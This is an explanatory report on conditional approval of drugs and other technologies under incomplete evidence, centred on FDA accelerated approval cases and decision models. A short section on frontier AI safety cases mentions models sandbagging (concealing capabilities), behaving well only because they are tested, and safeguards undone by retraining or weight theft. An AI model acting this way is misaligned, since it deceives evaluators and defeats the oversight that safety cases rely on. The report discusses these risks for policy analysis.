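# Conditional and provisional approval of technologies under incomplete safety evidence

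## What a conditional approval is

A conditional approval permits the use of a technology before the normally required evidence is complete, and it comes with duties. In March 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Madrigal Pharmaceuticals sell Rezdiffra, a pill for a fatty-liver disease that scars the liver, based on biopsies from the twelfth month of a 54-month trial. The full trial, which should show whether the drug prevents cirrhosis and death, is due to end in August 2028. Madrigal Pharmaceuticals (2026) reported that more than 50,000 patients were taking the drug by July 2026.

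Regulators of medicines, pesticides, nuclear reactors and automated vehicles have all granted conditional approvals. They do so when the missing evidence would take years to collect and people would lose something by waiting. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now raise a similar problem because companies release them even though nobody has a convincing general argument that they are safe.

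### The five working parts

A complete conditional approval has an entry test, exposure limits, a duty to gather more evidence, monitoring for harm, and a final decision to convert it to full approval or withdraw it. The Rezdiffra approval letter, in FDA's *Approval Package for Application Number 217785Orig1s000* (2024), contains all five.

The entry test is the lower standard of evidence that a technology must meet to be approved early. The FDA approved Rezdiffra through accelerated approval, which is open to drugs that treat serious conditions and meet an unmet need. Such a drug can qualify on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, if the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict that outcome. For Rezdiffra, the surrogate was the state of the liver under a microscope. The trial randomly assigned 888 patients to a placebo or to one of two doses.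 After a year, the disease had resolved without worsening of the scars in 24% to 36% of patients on the higher dose and in 9% to 13% of those on placebo. The ranges reflect different pathologists' readings. The difference in biopsies was sizeable, but the trial did not show how many patients would go on to cirrhosis, a transplant or death, because the disease usually takes years or decades to progress.

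Exposure limits restrict who may use a technology, where, how much or for what, while evidence is missing. FDA approved Rezdiffra only for adults with moderate to advanced liver scarring but no cirrhosis, and only alongside diet and exercise. This restricts which patients may take the drug, but not how many. FDA cited an estimate that 6 to 8 million Americans have the disease at that stage, and Madrigal Pharmaceuticals' sales of the drug reached $364.3 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Other regimes limit numbers or locations, as some permits for automated vehicles do.

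The evidence duty is the legal obligation to produce the missing evidence, usually by a deadline. Madrigal must finish the trial it has already begun, which counts cases of cirrhosis, liver decompensation (when the liver can no longer function adequately), transplants and deaths. It must submit the final report by March 2029 and provide progress updates about every 180 days until then.

Monitoring for harm runs alongside the trial. FDA asked Madrigal to report every case of liver injury, serious or not, on a 15-day schedule for three years, and to analyse the cases each quarter. Because these reports come from ordinary patients with no comparison group, they are a poor way to discover that a drug has no effect, but they can reveal a rare and striking injury that a trial of 888 people would miss.

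The last step is the decision to convert the conditional approval into a full one or withdraw it. FDA wrote that if the trial fails to confirm the benefit, or if Madrigal does not pursue it diligently, "we may withdraw this approval". The word "may" leaves FDA a choice, and if the agency does nothing, the drug stays on sale. Midodrine, a drug for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up, received accelerated approval in September 1996. In April 2024 it was still on FDA's *Ongoing* list of approvals that had not converted, nine years after the date originally agreed for its final study report.

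### How it differs from its neighbours

This report counts FDA's accelerated approval as conditional because it leaves a drug's clinical benefit unconfirmed, obliges the company to confirm it, and lets FDA withdraw the drug if the company can't. A pesticide registration or a reactor licence can share these features. In *Conditional Approval Proposals for FDA*, the law firm Morgan Lewis calls "conditional approval" a misnomer for accelerated approval, which is correct in American law, because FDA holds that these drugs meet the same legal standard of "substantial evidence" as any other and differ only in what the trials measured. The firm keeps the term for proposals to approve drugs on much thinner evidence, such as early-phase data or a plausible mechanism.

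Conditional approval resembles full approval with routine follow-up, since companies also continue to study fully approved drugs. In the Rezdiffra letter, FDA required both kinds of study. Besides the main 54-month trial, it ordered studies of pregnancy, breast milk and patients with severe kidney impairment, under a power that covers approved drugs generally. The case for the drug's benefit depends on the main trial but not on these additional studies, which examine specific risks to certain groups.

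A research permit allows a product to be used to gather evidence. Madrigal, for example, holds an "investigational new drug" file for Rezdiffra, which lets it give the drug to volunteers according to a protocol. A conditional approval lets people outside any study buy and use the product for what it offers, and most of them generate little evidence.

A waiver removes a requirement, whereas a deferral only postpones it. The same letter contains both. FDA waived studies in children under six because too few have the disease for a trial to be feasible. It deferred the studies for ages 6 to 17 and set dates for them, the last in February 2031.

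Another approach is a ban until proof, the ordinary rule for new drugs. Nobody may sell the product until the company has met the normal standard, which FDA has typically interpreted as requiring at least two randomized controlled trials.

The regimes in the table below differ most in how permission ends. In some, it expires on a set date unless the company acts to keep it, while in others it continues until the regulator acts to withdraw it.

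| Regime | What is admitted early | What is still missing | Does permission expire by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval (FDA) | Drugs for serious conditions | Confirmation that a better surrogate endpoint means longer or better life | No |
| Emergency use authorization (FDA) | Vaccines, drugs, tests and devices during a declared emergency | The evidence needed for full approval | Not on a fixed date; it ends with the emergency declaration behind it |
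| Conditional marketing authorisation (European Union) | Medicines for unmet needs | Comprehensive clinical data | Yes, after one year unless renewed |
| Conditional registration (US Environmental Protection Agency) | Pesticides | Some of the required studies on health or the environment | Usually not |
| Provisional operating licence (US nuclear regulators) | Power reactors | Answers to remaining safety questions | On paper, yes; a timely application keeps it in force |
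| Interim design acceptance (UK nuclear regulators) | Reactor designs, before construction | Resolution of listed design issues | Little turns on expiry, since building needs separate consent |
| Automated-vehicle permits and exemptions (US) | Vehicles in limited places, conditions or numbers | Enough driving experience to establish how safe they are | Depends on the permit |

### Two ways to be wrong

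A regulator that decides on incomplete evidence can approve something harmful or useless, or hold back something useful. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) gives examples of both errors from drug regulation.

In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug initially priced at $56,000 a year, on evidence so uncertain that three members of its advisory committee resigned over the decision. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in children, followed in 2023, and several children died after treatment. Most accelerated approvals have not had such problems. The conference poster *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, which covers 1992 to 2025, reports that 8% were withdrawn for lack of benefit and 2% over safety. Those shares could rise, because drugs with unfinished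 trials may still fail.

The route exists to avoid the opposite error, making patients wait too long for treatments that could help them. FDA's *Project Confirm* recounts that the agency developed accelerated approval in 1992 because trial standards Congress had set decades earlier kept new treatments from people who were dying during the HIV/AIDS crisis. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had gained 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. The estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the drugs, but even a much smaller figure would mean that some patients die sooner under a policy of always waiting.

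The harm from delaying an approval is easy to overlook. When a child dies after an approved treatment, the medical record points to the drug. But if someone dies of a disease while an effective drug is still in review, the death looks like any other from that disease, and the family may never learn that the drug existed. So public anger falls mostly on approvals that go wrong, and an agency that wants to avoid blame has a reason to wait longer than patients would choose.

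A stricter entry test approves fewer bad products but also rejects more good ones. Better evidence reduces both errors, but it takes time to gather. Regulators use conditional approval to try to provide the benefits early, limit the damage if their early judgement was wrong, and make sure the evidence is still gathered. If they don't enforce the duty to produce that evidence, they have only lowered the entry test.

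### The evidence gap in frontier AI

The evidence gap is the difference between the evidence a regulator would normally require and the evidence that exists when it must decide. For Rezdiffra, the missing evidence is specified precisely, as the results of one numbered trial with a list of outcomes to count and a month by which it must finish. For frontier AI, it is much harder to say what evidence is missing.

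Discussion of the problem usually starts with the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies. A safety case needs a central claim, and the three main candidates for AI models are inability, control and alignment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) takes these three from work published in 2024.

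An inability argument is the claim that a model cannot cause serious harm whatever anyone does with it. Developers relied on this argument while models were weaker. They could give a model dangerous tasks, such as steps towards a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and show that it failed. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on other safeguards. If the model can't do the task, it hardly matters who is asking, whether the filters work, or whether a thief has copied the model.

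The argument loses force as models improve, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that frontier systems have become more autonomous, general and intelligent. Developers can try to remove a dangerous ability through machine unlearning, but making the removal robust has remained difficult. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, since the testers may have failed to elicit it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also raises the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a model conceals what it can do.

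A control argument concedes that the model could do serious harm and relies on safeguards to prevent it, such as training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, checking accounts and monitoring use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) requires that the restrictions hold, that nobody modifies the model to get around them, and that nobody steals its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If any of these conditions fails, so does the argument. The paper also shows how easily the categories are confused, because it groups refusal training with the claim that a system is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". A model that refuses in every tested scenario may still have the ability to do serious harm, and someone who retrains it may recover that ability. Evidence of refusal therefore supports little more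 than a claim about safeguards under test conditions.

An alignment argument is an argument that the model would not try to cause harm even if it could. It needs evidence about the model's motives, or whatever plays that role in a model. Good behaviour in tests is ambiguous evidence, because a model might behave well either because it is well-intentioned or because it is being tested. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* agrees with earlier researchers who assume, as a precaution, that the AI is misaligned and do not argue from alignment at all. This is sensible, and it means that the case for safety depends mostly on the safeguards.

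Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think much of the AI work on safety cases uses the term without enough of the method. Engineers justify an aircraft engine by the decisions they made throughout its design, and testing is only one step. In AI safety cases, Feakins and colleagues argue, a model counts as safe to release because its developer looked for problems at the end and found none. They think this can be fixed and give a worked example of a fuller approach, but their criticism matters for any regulator that would accept such a document as its entry test.

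Frontier AI also lacks a settled "normal" standard of evidence for a conditional approval to fall short of. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of these systems, and note that most AI risk standards predate frontier AI and address narrower systems. The available evidence also varies by risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while evidence for some other risks, especially those that depend on future abilities, comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A regulator could therefore ask for fairly ordinary incident data on fraud or hacking, but to ask for a confirmatory study of whether a model might deceive its developers, it would first have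 to decide what such a study would look like.

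## When approving early is better than waiting

Suppose a product is either good or bad, and a study will determine which. A regulator can approve it now, while the study runs, or wait for the result. The better choice depends on five quantities: the probability that the product is bad, its yearly benefit if it is good, its yearly harm if it is bad, the length of the study, and how long a bad product stays in use after the study ends.

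Suppose a product has a 0.8 probability of being good, bringing a benefit of 10 a year, and a 0.2 probability of being bad, causing harm of 30 a year. The units could be healthy years of life or millions of dollars. Each year of early use brings an expected benefit of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and an expected harm of 0.2 × 30 = 6, a net gain of 2. If the study takes two years, approving now gains 4 compared with waiting. After the study, both policies have the same results, because the regulator allows a good product and bans a bad one either way.

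In general, early approval gains

T × [(1 − p) × B − p × L] − D × p × L

where p is the probability that the product is bad, B the yearly benefit, L the yearly harm, T the length of the study and D the delay before a bad product leaves use. The table changes one part of the example at a time. Its last row assumes that the product has a useful life of ten years.

| Change to the example | Calculation | Early approval compared with waiting |
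|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × (8 − 6) | +4 |
| A bad product stays in use three years too long | 4 − 3 × 6 | −14 |
| A bad product also has a 5% chance each year of causing an accident that costs 1,000 | 2 × (2 − 10) | −16 |
| Approval stops the study | 10 × 2 − 8 × 8 | −44 |

An eight-month delay in withdrawing a bad product is enough to cancel the gain of 4 from early approval. A three-year delay adds 90 to the harm from a bad product, and since one product in five is bad, the average added harm is 18 per product. With prompt withdrawal, early approval is better than waiting as long as the chance of a bad product is below 25%, but with a three-year delay that limit falls to about 12%. Delays that long do occur in drug regulation.

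The risk of an accident adds an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10 a year, which turns a yearly gain of 2 into a loss of 8. Removing the product on the day the study ends doesn't solve this, because the accident can happen before then. The chance of an accident within the two years is only about 2%, so the approval would probably look like a success. Regulators who judged such approvals by their outcomes would therefore wrongly keep granting them.

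### When approval stops the study

The first three rows assume that the study goes ahead whether or not the regulator approves the product, but approval can undermine the study. Patients who can get a treatment from their doctor have little reason to enter a trial that might give them a placebo, and a company that already sells the product has less to gain from finishing the study. If the study never finishes, the regulator never learns what kind of product it approved, and the public gains an expected 2 a year for ten years, or 20 in all. If the regulator had waited, the public would have gained nothing for two years and then an expected 8 a year for eight years, or 64 in all.

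Health economists use this argument to support "only in research" policies, under which a health service pays for a treatment only for patients in a study. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, can recommend this. Whether the policy is right depends mostly on whether the study could still be completed if the treatment were in general use. If it could, the restriction withholds an expected gain from everyone outside the study. A trial that is already under way, as Rezdiffra's was, is more likely to be completed than one that still has to recruit, although patients on placebo may leave once pharmacies stock the drug. If nobody funds the research, "only in research" amounts to a refusal. Patients who can get a treatment only by joining a study are also under some pressure to join, which weakens their consent.

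Approval may only slow the study down. If it stretches a two-year study to five years, the loss is 14, the same as for a three-year delay in withdrawal, because a bad product stays in use for just as long.

### Option value

If a decision cannot be reversed, that can be a reason to wait, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did the economist Claude Henry in a separate paper the same year. Fisher gives a short proof in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997).

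A planner can permanently develop a tract of land now or wait until a second period, when the planner will know θ, the net benefit of development in that period. Undeveloped land has a value of zero. A planner who waits will develop the land only if θ is positive, so the expected value is E[max(θ, 0)], where E is the average over possible outcomes. A planner who ignores the coming information would decide on the average alone and expect max(E[θ], 0). By Jensen's inequality, the first value is never smaller than the second, and the difference between them is the option value.

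In the product example, a regulator that knows the study's result allows the product only if it is good and expects 8 a year, while a regulator without the result allows it regardless and expects 2. The option value is therefore 6 for each of the eight years after the study, or 48 in total. An irreversible approval gives up this 48 to gain 4 in the first two years, a net loss of 44 compared with waiting. The loss is the same if approval stops the study, because the regulator then has no result to act on.

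Investment theory defines option value differently from environmental economics, though Fisher argued that the two definitions were formally equivalent. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes them. The environmental definition measures the value of learning to someone who has decided to wait (48 here), while the investment definition measures the net value of waiting (44).

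The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out in a chapter on the subject that the argument for waiting works only if waiting brings new information. Otherwise, the option to wait is worth nothing and delay has only drawbacks. The original proofs also cover all-or-nothing decisions, and they do not hold in general for decisions about how much to develop, which are closer to the choice a regulator makes when it approves a product for limited use.

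### Learning from use

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the planner learns by waiting. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) assumes instead that nobody learns the effects of an activity until a firm undertakes it. The regulator can block the activity at the start, or allow it, observe the result and then, if necessary, order the firm to undo it at a cost.

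This can justify approving a product that the regulator expects to be harmful. If the chance of a bad product in the example rises to 0.3, a year of use brings an expected loss of 2. Suppose that year reveals whether the product is good or bad, and five more years of use could follow. A good product would then bring another 50, which is an expected gain of 35 at a probability of 0.7. If removing a bad product costs 20, the expected cost of removal is 6. The expected net gain from approval is therefore 35 − 2 − 6 = 27, and approval remains worthwhile unless removal costs more than 110.

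Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove the general rule that the regulator should block an activity in advance only if its expected effect is negative and the cost of undoing it exceeds some threshold. They also prove that greater uncertainty around the same average raises the threshold, which strengthens the case for approval, because the regulator can keep a product that turns out unusually well and withdraw one that turns out badly. But the regulator cannot undo harm from the first period.

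Firms can also make an approval more expensive to reverse. European and American authorities let Facebook buy WhatsApp in 2014, and the US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook six years later. By then, Facebook had begun to integrate the services, which made a break-up more expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren expect such behaviour from a firm that fears reversal. They also find that this fear can stop firms from starting useful activities, so a regulator sometimes does better by promising a lenient review or no review.

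### Approval as a game

Companies decide which studies to run and when to apply for approval, and they usually know more about their products than the regulator does. *A Theory of Approval Regulation* (Carpenter and Ting, 2004) models this as a game. The company starts with some private knowledge of its product's quality. It can run up to two tests, each of which costs money and ends in a public success or failure, and it can apply or give up along the way. The regulator sees the test results but not the company's private knowledge, and it has a quality standard that no untested product can be expected to meet.

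In Carpenter and Ting's model, firms with the most promising products tend to apply earliest, while weaker products go through more testing. The regulator can deter the worst products by sometimes rejecting applications, but it cannot screen out those just below its standard. Carpenter and Ting also find that the regulator usually benefits from a fairly low standard, because a higher one would lose good products. Their model relies on the firm being unable to hide a failed test. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note that Carpenter and Ting's 2007 model also makes every experiment public, whereas real companies can sometimes see trial records that the regulator can't.

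In *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani model how much research a company will pay for. They assume that approval is irreversible, that research results are public, and that the company profits from approval whether the product is good or bad. As results arrive, the company and the regulator revise the probability that the product is good. The company gives up if the probability falls too low, and the regulator approves the product if it rises high enough.

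A regulator that had to decide immediately would approve once the expected benefit outweighed the expected harm. With the payoffs of 10 and −30 used above, that happens when the product is 75% likely to be good. If the company can apply only once, it stops its research at this point, because approval is already certain. A regulator that can ask for more research will set a higher bar. But a higher bar makes research a worse investment, so the company abandons doubtful products sooner, including some that are good. Henry and Ottaviani prove that the company and the regulator both do better if the regulator commits in advance to a bar between these two. When research is costly enough, society may do best if the company controls the timing and applies once.

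All the research in this model happens before approval. The company gathers only as much evidence as it needs to get approved, which suggests that it would have no reason to pay for a confirmatory trial once it is selling the product. It would need a deadline with a penalty, or a believable threat that approval will be withdrawn.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) adds a second stage, in which people learn from use and the regulator can withdraw the product. Without regulation, the company in this model would start selling at once and never stop. The regulator sets one standard for approval and another for withdrawal. If a good product would bring large benefits that the company cannot turn into profit, the company does too little research, and the regulator should make both standards more lenient to encourage it. In a 2021 revision of the paper, Henry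 and colleagues apply this to COVID-19 vaccines and conclude that regulators should approve them earlier and move quickly to learning from use. The argument assumes that the regulator will withdraw the product when the evidence meets the standard for withdrawal. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult for drugs, because monitoring after approval is hard.

### The conditions for early approval

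Approving early is better than waiting when three conditions hold. First, the missing evidence has to arrive, either from use or from a parallel study that approval doesn't disrupt. Otherwise the interval T has no end, and the regulator keeps accepting harm from bad products for a little early benefit. Second, the harm during the interval must be bounded and reversible, because a large enough accident outweighs any benefit from a few years of early use. Third, withdrawal must be quick, which keeps D small. This depends on the product as well as the regulator, because patients can stop taking a pill but may be unable to have an implant removed safely.

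Besides meeting the conditions, the early use must be worth its risk. Either its expected benefit in the interval must exceed its expected harm, or the regulator must learn something from it that is valuable enough to make up the difference.

Limiting exposure makes a bad bet smaller but doesn't make it a good one. If the regulator allows a tenth of normal use, the expected benefit and the expected harm both fall to a tenth, so a gain of 4 becomes 0.4 and a loss of 16 becomes 1.6. A limit helps more when it directs the product to the people who stand to gain most, as FDA did when it restricted Rezdiffra to patients with moderate to advanced scarring. It also helps more when use produces the evidence. In the example with a 30% chance of a bad product, allowing a tenth of normal use would cut the first year's expected loss from 2 to 0.2, and the regulator might learn almost as much. Limited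 use can reveal common harms, but a small fleet of automated vehicles can drive for years without revealing a rare kind of crash.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

These calculations need numbers such as 0.2 and 5%, and Carpenter and Ezell, writing about frontier AI, doubt that a regulator can always supply them. They cite the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. With a new technology, even the list may be incomplete. Drug regulators know that they should look for liver damage, how to measure it, and how often it leads to a transplant or death. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that medicine took a century or more to build up this knowledge. Without similar knowledge, a regulator cannot estimate how much harm a typical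 accident would do, let alone how likely one is.

Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology", in which people work out in detail how a technology could cause harm, much as military planners do in war games, before anyone tries to attach numbers. Toxicologists also described the effects of poisons before they had good statistics on them. The risk is that regulators will decide based on the most frightening story. If a regulator assigns an unlimited loss to one imagined disaster, no benefit can outweigh it, however unlikely the disaster is. Carpenter and Ezell warn against rules that do this, and ask regulators to consider how people would respond to a disaster as well as how it might begin.

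A regulator can also start by calculating the level of risk at which approving early and waiting are equally good. In the accident example, that level is a 1% chance each year that a bad product causes an accident, so the regulator only has to judge whether the true figure is higher or lower. This is useful if all the credible estimates fall on the same side of 1%. If they run from 0.1% to 10%, the comparison doesn't settle the decision, and two years of use would add little evidence, because even a product with a 5% yearly risk has a nine in ten chance of going two years without an accident.

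Carpenter also suggests learning from regulation by starting with light requirements, such as registration or reports of harm, and revising them with experience. American drug law developed in stages. A 1906 act let the government remove products from the market, a 1938 act required approval before sale, and amendments in 1962 required proof that drugs work. But much of the learning came from disasters. Congress passed the 1938 act after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, and the 1962 amendments after thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects. Carpenter concedes that the worst AI risks might create conditions that are hard to escape, in which case revising the rules afterward would be too late.

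## Approval on a proxy measure: FDA accelerated approval

Rezdiffra reached the market through accelerated approval, based on biopsies. The FDA granted this type of approval 278 times between 1992 and 2021. Kaltenboeck and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses the value of medical treatments, estimate that about 200 drugs are now on the market under accelerated approval and that its use has grown dramatically since the late 2010s.

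### The 1992 rule

During the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, patients and advocacy groups demanded that FDA reconsider how it approved drugs for incurable, fatal diseases, according to the biotechnology trade association BIO (2022). FDA changed its practice before it wrote a rule, approving Bristol-Myers Squibb's HIV drug didanosine in October 1991 because the drug raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys.

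In April 1992 FDA proposed to turn this into a general procedure. *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is "Inconsistent" with FD&C Act*, a report that summer in the trade newsletter The Pink Sheet, describes the dispute that followed. Paul Leber, who headed FDA's neurological drugs division, publicly argued that the law required "substantial evidence" from trials and that experts' speculation about unproven surrogates didn't qualify. He feared the rule would bring to market "large numbers of clinically ineffective but pharmacologically active drugs". Paul Meier, an outside adviser from the University of Chicago, supported the rule's goals but asked why drugs that had met the ordinary standard would need extra studies afterwards. He wanted FDA to restore the rule's original title, "conditional approval".

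FDA answered both objections in the final rule it issued that December, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992). It said, as it still does, that these drugs meet the same standard of evidence as any other. It also noted that it had long approved blood-pressure drugs for lowering blood pressure, without waiting for data on strokes. But FDA conceded that the evidence linking blood pressure to strokes was much stronger than the evidence it would accept under the new rule. Congress put the procedure into statute in 1997 and rewrote it in 2012.

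### What the test relaxes

The current law is section 506(c) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, codified as *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*. As with Rezdiffra, the drug must treat a serious condition and affect a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". A company can instead use an early clinical result, such as a change in symptoms, if it is reasonably likely to predict an effect on death or irreversible harm. FDA must consider the disease's severity and rarity, and whether patients have other treatments.

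A company therefore has to support two claims. It needs adequate and well-controlled trials to show that the drug changes the surrogate, as it would for full approval. It can use weaker evidence, such as population studies or knowledge of how the disease works, to show that the change will probably help patients. The law leaves much of this second question to judgement. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, notes that neither federal law nor FDA defines a precise threshold for "reasonably likely". An official who accepts a 30% chance of benefit and one who requires 70% could both claim to be applying the law.

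The law doesn't relax the demand for safety data in the same way. The company must still show that the drug is safe for its intended use, meaning that its benefits outweigh its risks. In practice, though, FDA often knows less about the risks, because a trial just long enough to measure a marker can miss harms that a longer and larger trial would reveal. FDA must also weigh known side effects against a benefit that nobody has measured.

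### How a surrogate can mislead

A drug's effect on patients can be split roughly into two parts:

effect on patients = (change in the marker × benefit per unit of change) + effects by other routes

An early trial measures how much a drug changes the marker. FDA has to judge from other evidence how much a given change benefits patients. The drug may also affect patients in ways that don't involve the marker, and these effects may only become visible in larger trials.

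If the marker is only a by-product of the disease, changing it does not help the patient. Paracetamol, for example, lowers a fever without curing the infection that caused it. A correlation between the marker and the outcome is therefore not enough to show that the marker is a good surrogate. Patients with less of some protein in their blood might live longer even though a drug that removes the protein does nothing for them. Kaltenboeck and colleagues stress that a good surrogate has to predict how the outcome changes after treatment. Researchers can check this by comparing many trials to see whether the drugs that moved the marker most also helped patients most.

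A drug can also improve the marker but cause harm in another way. In 1992, FDA gave the example of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs that doctors expected to prevent deaths by suppressing extra heartbeats. The drugs suppressed the beats, but patients who took them were more likely to die. Similarly, FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth, but patients did not live longer on it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute this to deaths caused by the treatment.

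Even when a surrogate is sound, a drug may change it too little to help patients. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost none of the muscle protein dystrophin. People with a milder form of the disease typically have 10% to 50% of the normal amount, and key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise levels to at least 10% to be reasonably likely to help. In trials of eteplirsen, levels stayed below 1%. The review team recommended rejection, and the outside advisers voted 8 to 6 that the evidence was insufficient. The director of FDA's drug centre nevertheless approved the drug in 2016, and the FDA commissioner upheld the decision. The director argued that the disease was fatal and had no treatment, and that without approval the company would lack the money to continue its research. The company's need for money may be a reason to want the drug approved, but it isn't evidence that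 such a small amount of dystrophin helps.

That decision also lowered the standard for later drugs. Between 2019 and 2021 FDA approved three more Duchenne drugs with similar effects on dystrophin. According to HHS OIG, a reviewer of one of them found no clear evidence that it met the "reasonably likely" standard, but felt bound by the earlier approvals.

Validated surrogates, such as blood pressure and LDL cholesterol, are at the other end of the scale, and FDA accepts them for full approval without a confirmatory trial. The boundary between the two groups is blurred. *Confirming Hope*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that FDA officials used to describe analyses pooling many trials as the usual minimum for validation, but have more recently cited a wider range of evidence, including laboratory models and knowledge of the disease's causes. Full approval based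 on a surrogate is also common. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports on a study of adult cancer drugs over two decades, in which most approvals were regular ones that expanded a drug's uses based on surrogates. Companies that receive such approvals do not have to confirm the drug's benefit afterward, as they would under accelerated approval.

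### Aducanumab and lecanemab

Alzheimer's patients have clumps, or plaques, of a protein called amyloid in their brains. Many researchers think these plaques set off the damage that causes dementia. If so, removing them should slow the disease. Biogen developed the antibody aducanumab, later sold as Aduhelm, to remove them.

Biogen ran two identical trials to test whether the drug slowed cognitive decline. An interim analysis suggested it might not, and the company stopped both trials early. When the remaining data came in, one trial had a positive result and the other did not. FDA staff then worked with Biogen to find out why the results differed. HHS OIG found records of five meetings between July 2019 and July 2020, while a congressional investigation counted at least 40. An internal FDA review found the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects".

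Biogen applied for full approval. In November 2020, when RAPS reported the outcome, FDA put four questions to a committee of 11 outside advisers.

| Question to the advisers | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the positive trial, on its own, strongly support effectiveness? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support effectiveness? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
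| Considering all the data, is the positive trial primary evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

FDA did not ask the committee to vote on accelerated approval, or on whether removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. It turned to accelerated approval after the committee's vote. FDA's statisticians opposed any approval because they saw no compelling link between amyloid and benefit, and because the trials had been designed to measure cognition. Two other groups of reviewers favoured full approval. Three senior officials chose accelerated approval, arguing that greater amyloid removal went with better outcomes in the positive trial, and that evidence from similar drugs in development supported the same link.

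The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 and gave Biogen until 2030 to report the results of a follow-up trial. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in certain trials. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug and end the follow-up trial, so it will probably remain unclear whether aducanumab works.

A surrogate is normally useful because nobody has yet measured the outcome that matters. Biogen had already measured cognition, the outcome that mattered here, twice, with conflicting results. FDA relied on a prediction about cognition instead of this direct but ambiguous evidence. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and regulation, who named this kind of "salvage option" as a sign that a drug is less likely to succeed.

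In January 2023, FDA granted accelerated approval to a second amyloid antibody, lecanemab, which Biogen had developed with the Japanese company Eisai. FDA converted this to full approval later that year, after a confirmatory trial verified that lecanemab benefits patients. Patients and doctors waited months for that confirmation, whereas they could have waited almost nine years for aducanumab's.

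Lecanemab's success makes the case for amyloid as a surrogate stronger than it was in 2021, but it does not show that aducanumab worked. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count eight plaque-clearing antibodies that companies have tested in large randomised trials, and report that only donanemab, which FDA fully approved in 2024, and lecanemab showed any sign of slowing cognitive decline. They seem to treat aducanumab's split result as a failure, but even if it were a success, most of the antibodies would have removed plaques without a visible benefit to patients. In its latest guidance on Alzheimer's drugs, FDA still allows companies to use amyloid as a surrogate and encourages them to look for others.

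### The inspector general's review

The dispute over aducanumab led HHS OIG to examine whether FDA had handled other accelerated approvals in the same way. Its staff reviewed 24 of the 278 approvals, choosing 10 that interviewees had called concerning and drawing 14 at random from the other 268. They read FDA's files on each drug and checked whether the analysis had followed the original plan, whether reviewers or advisers had objected, and what meetings FDA had held with the company. They did not judge whether FDA was right to approve the drugs.

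The review, published in January 2025, raised concerns about 3 of the 24 drugs: aducanumab, eteplirsen and hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a drug to prevent premature birth. For aducanumab and eteplirsen, FDA had relied on analyses outside the original plan. FDA reviewers had doubts about all three drugs, and records of some meetings about aducanumab appeared to be missing from the files. HHS OIG recommended that FDA define when an application should go to a council of senior officials, based on factors such as disagreement among reviewers. FDA refused, calling this an inefficient use of the officials' time.

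All three drugs with problems came from the 10 that critics had already named, so three in 24 is not an estimate of how often such problems occur. The random sample of 14 produced none, which is reassuring but weak evidence. If a tenth of the other 268 approvals had similar problems, a random 14 would miss them all more than a fifth of the time. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) correctly reported that the review had uncovered no systemic problems, but the sample was too small to rule them out.

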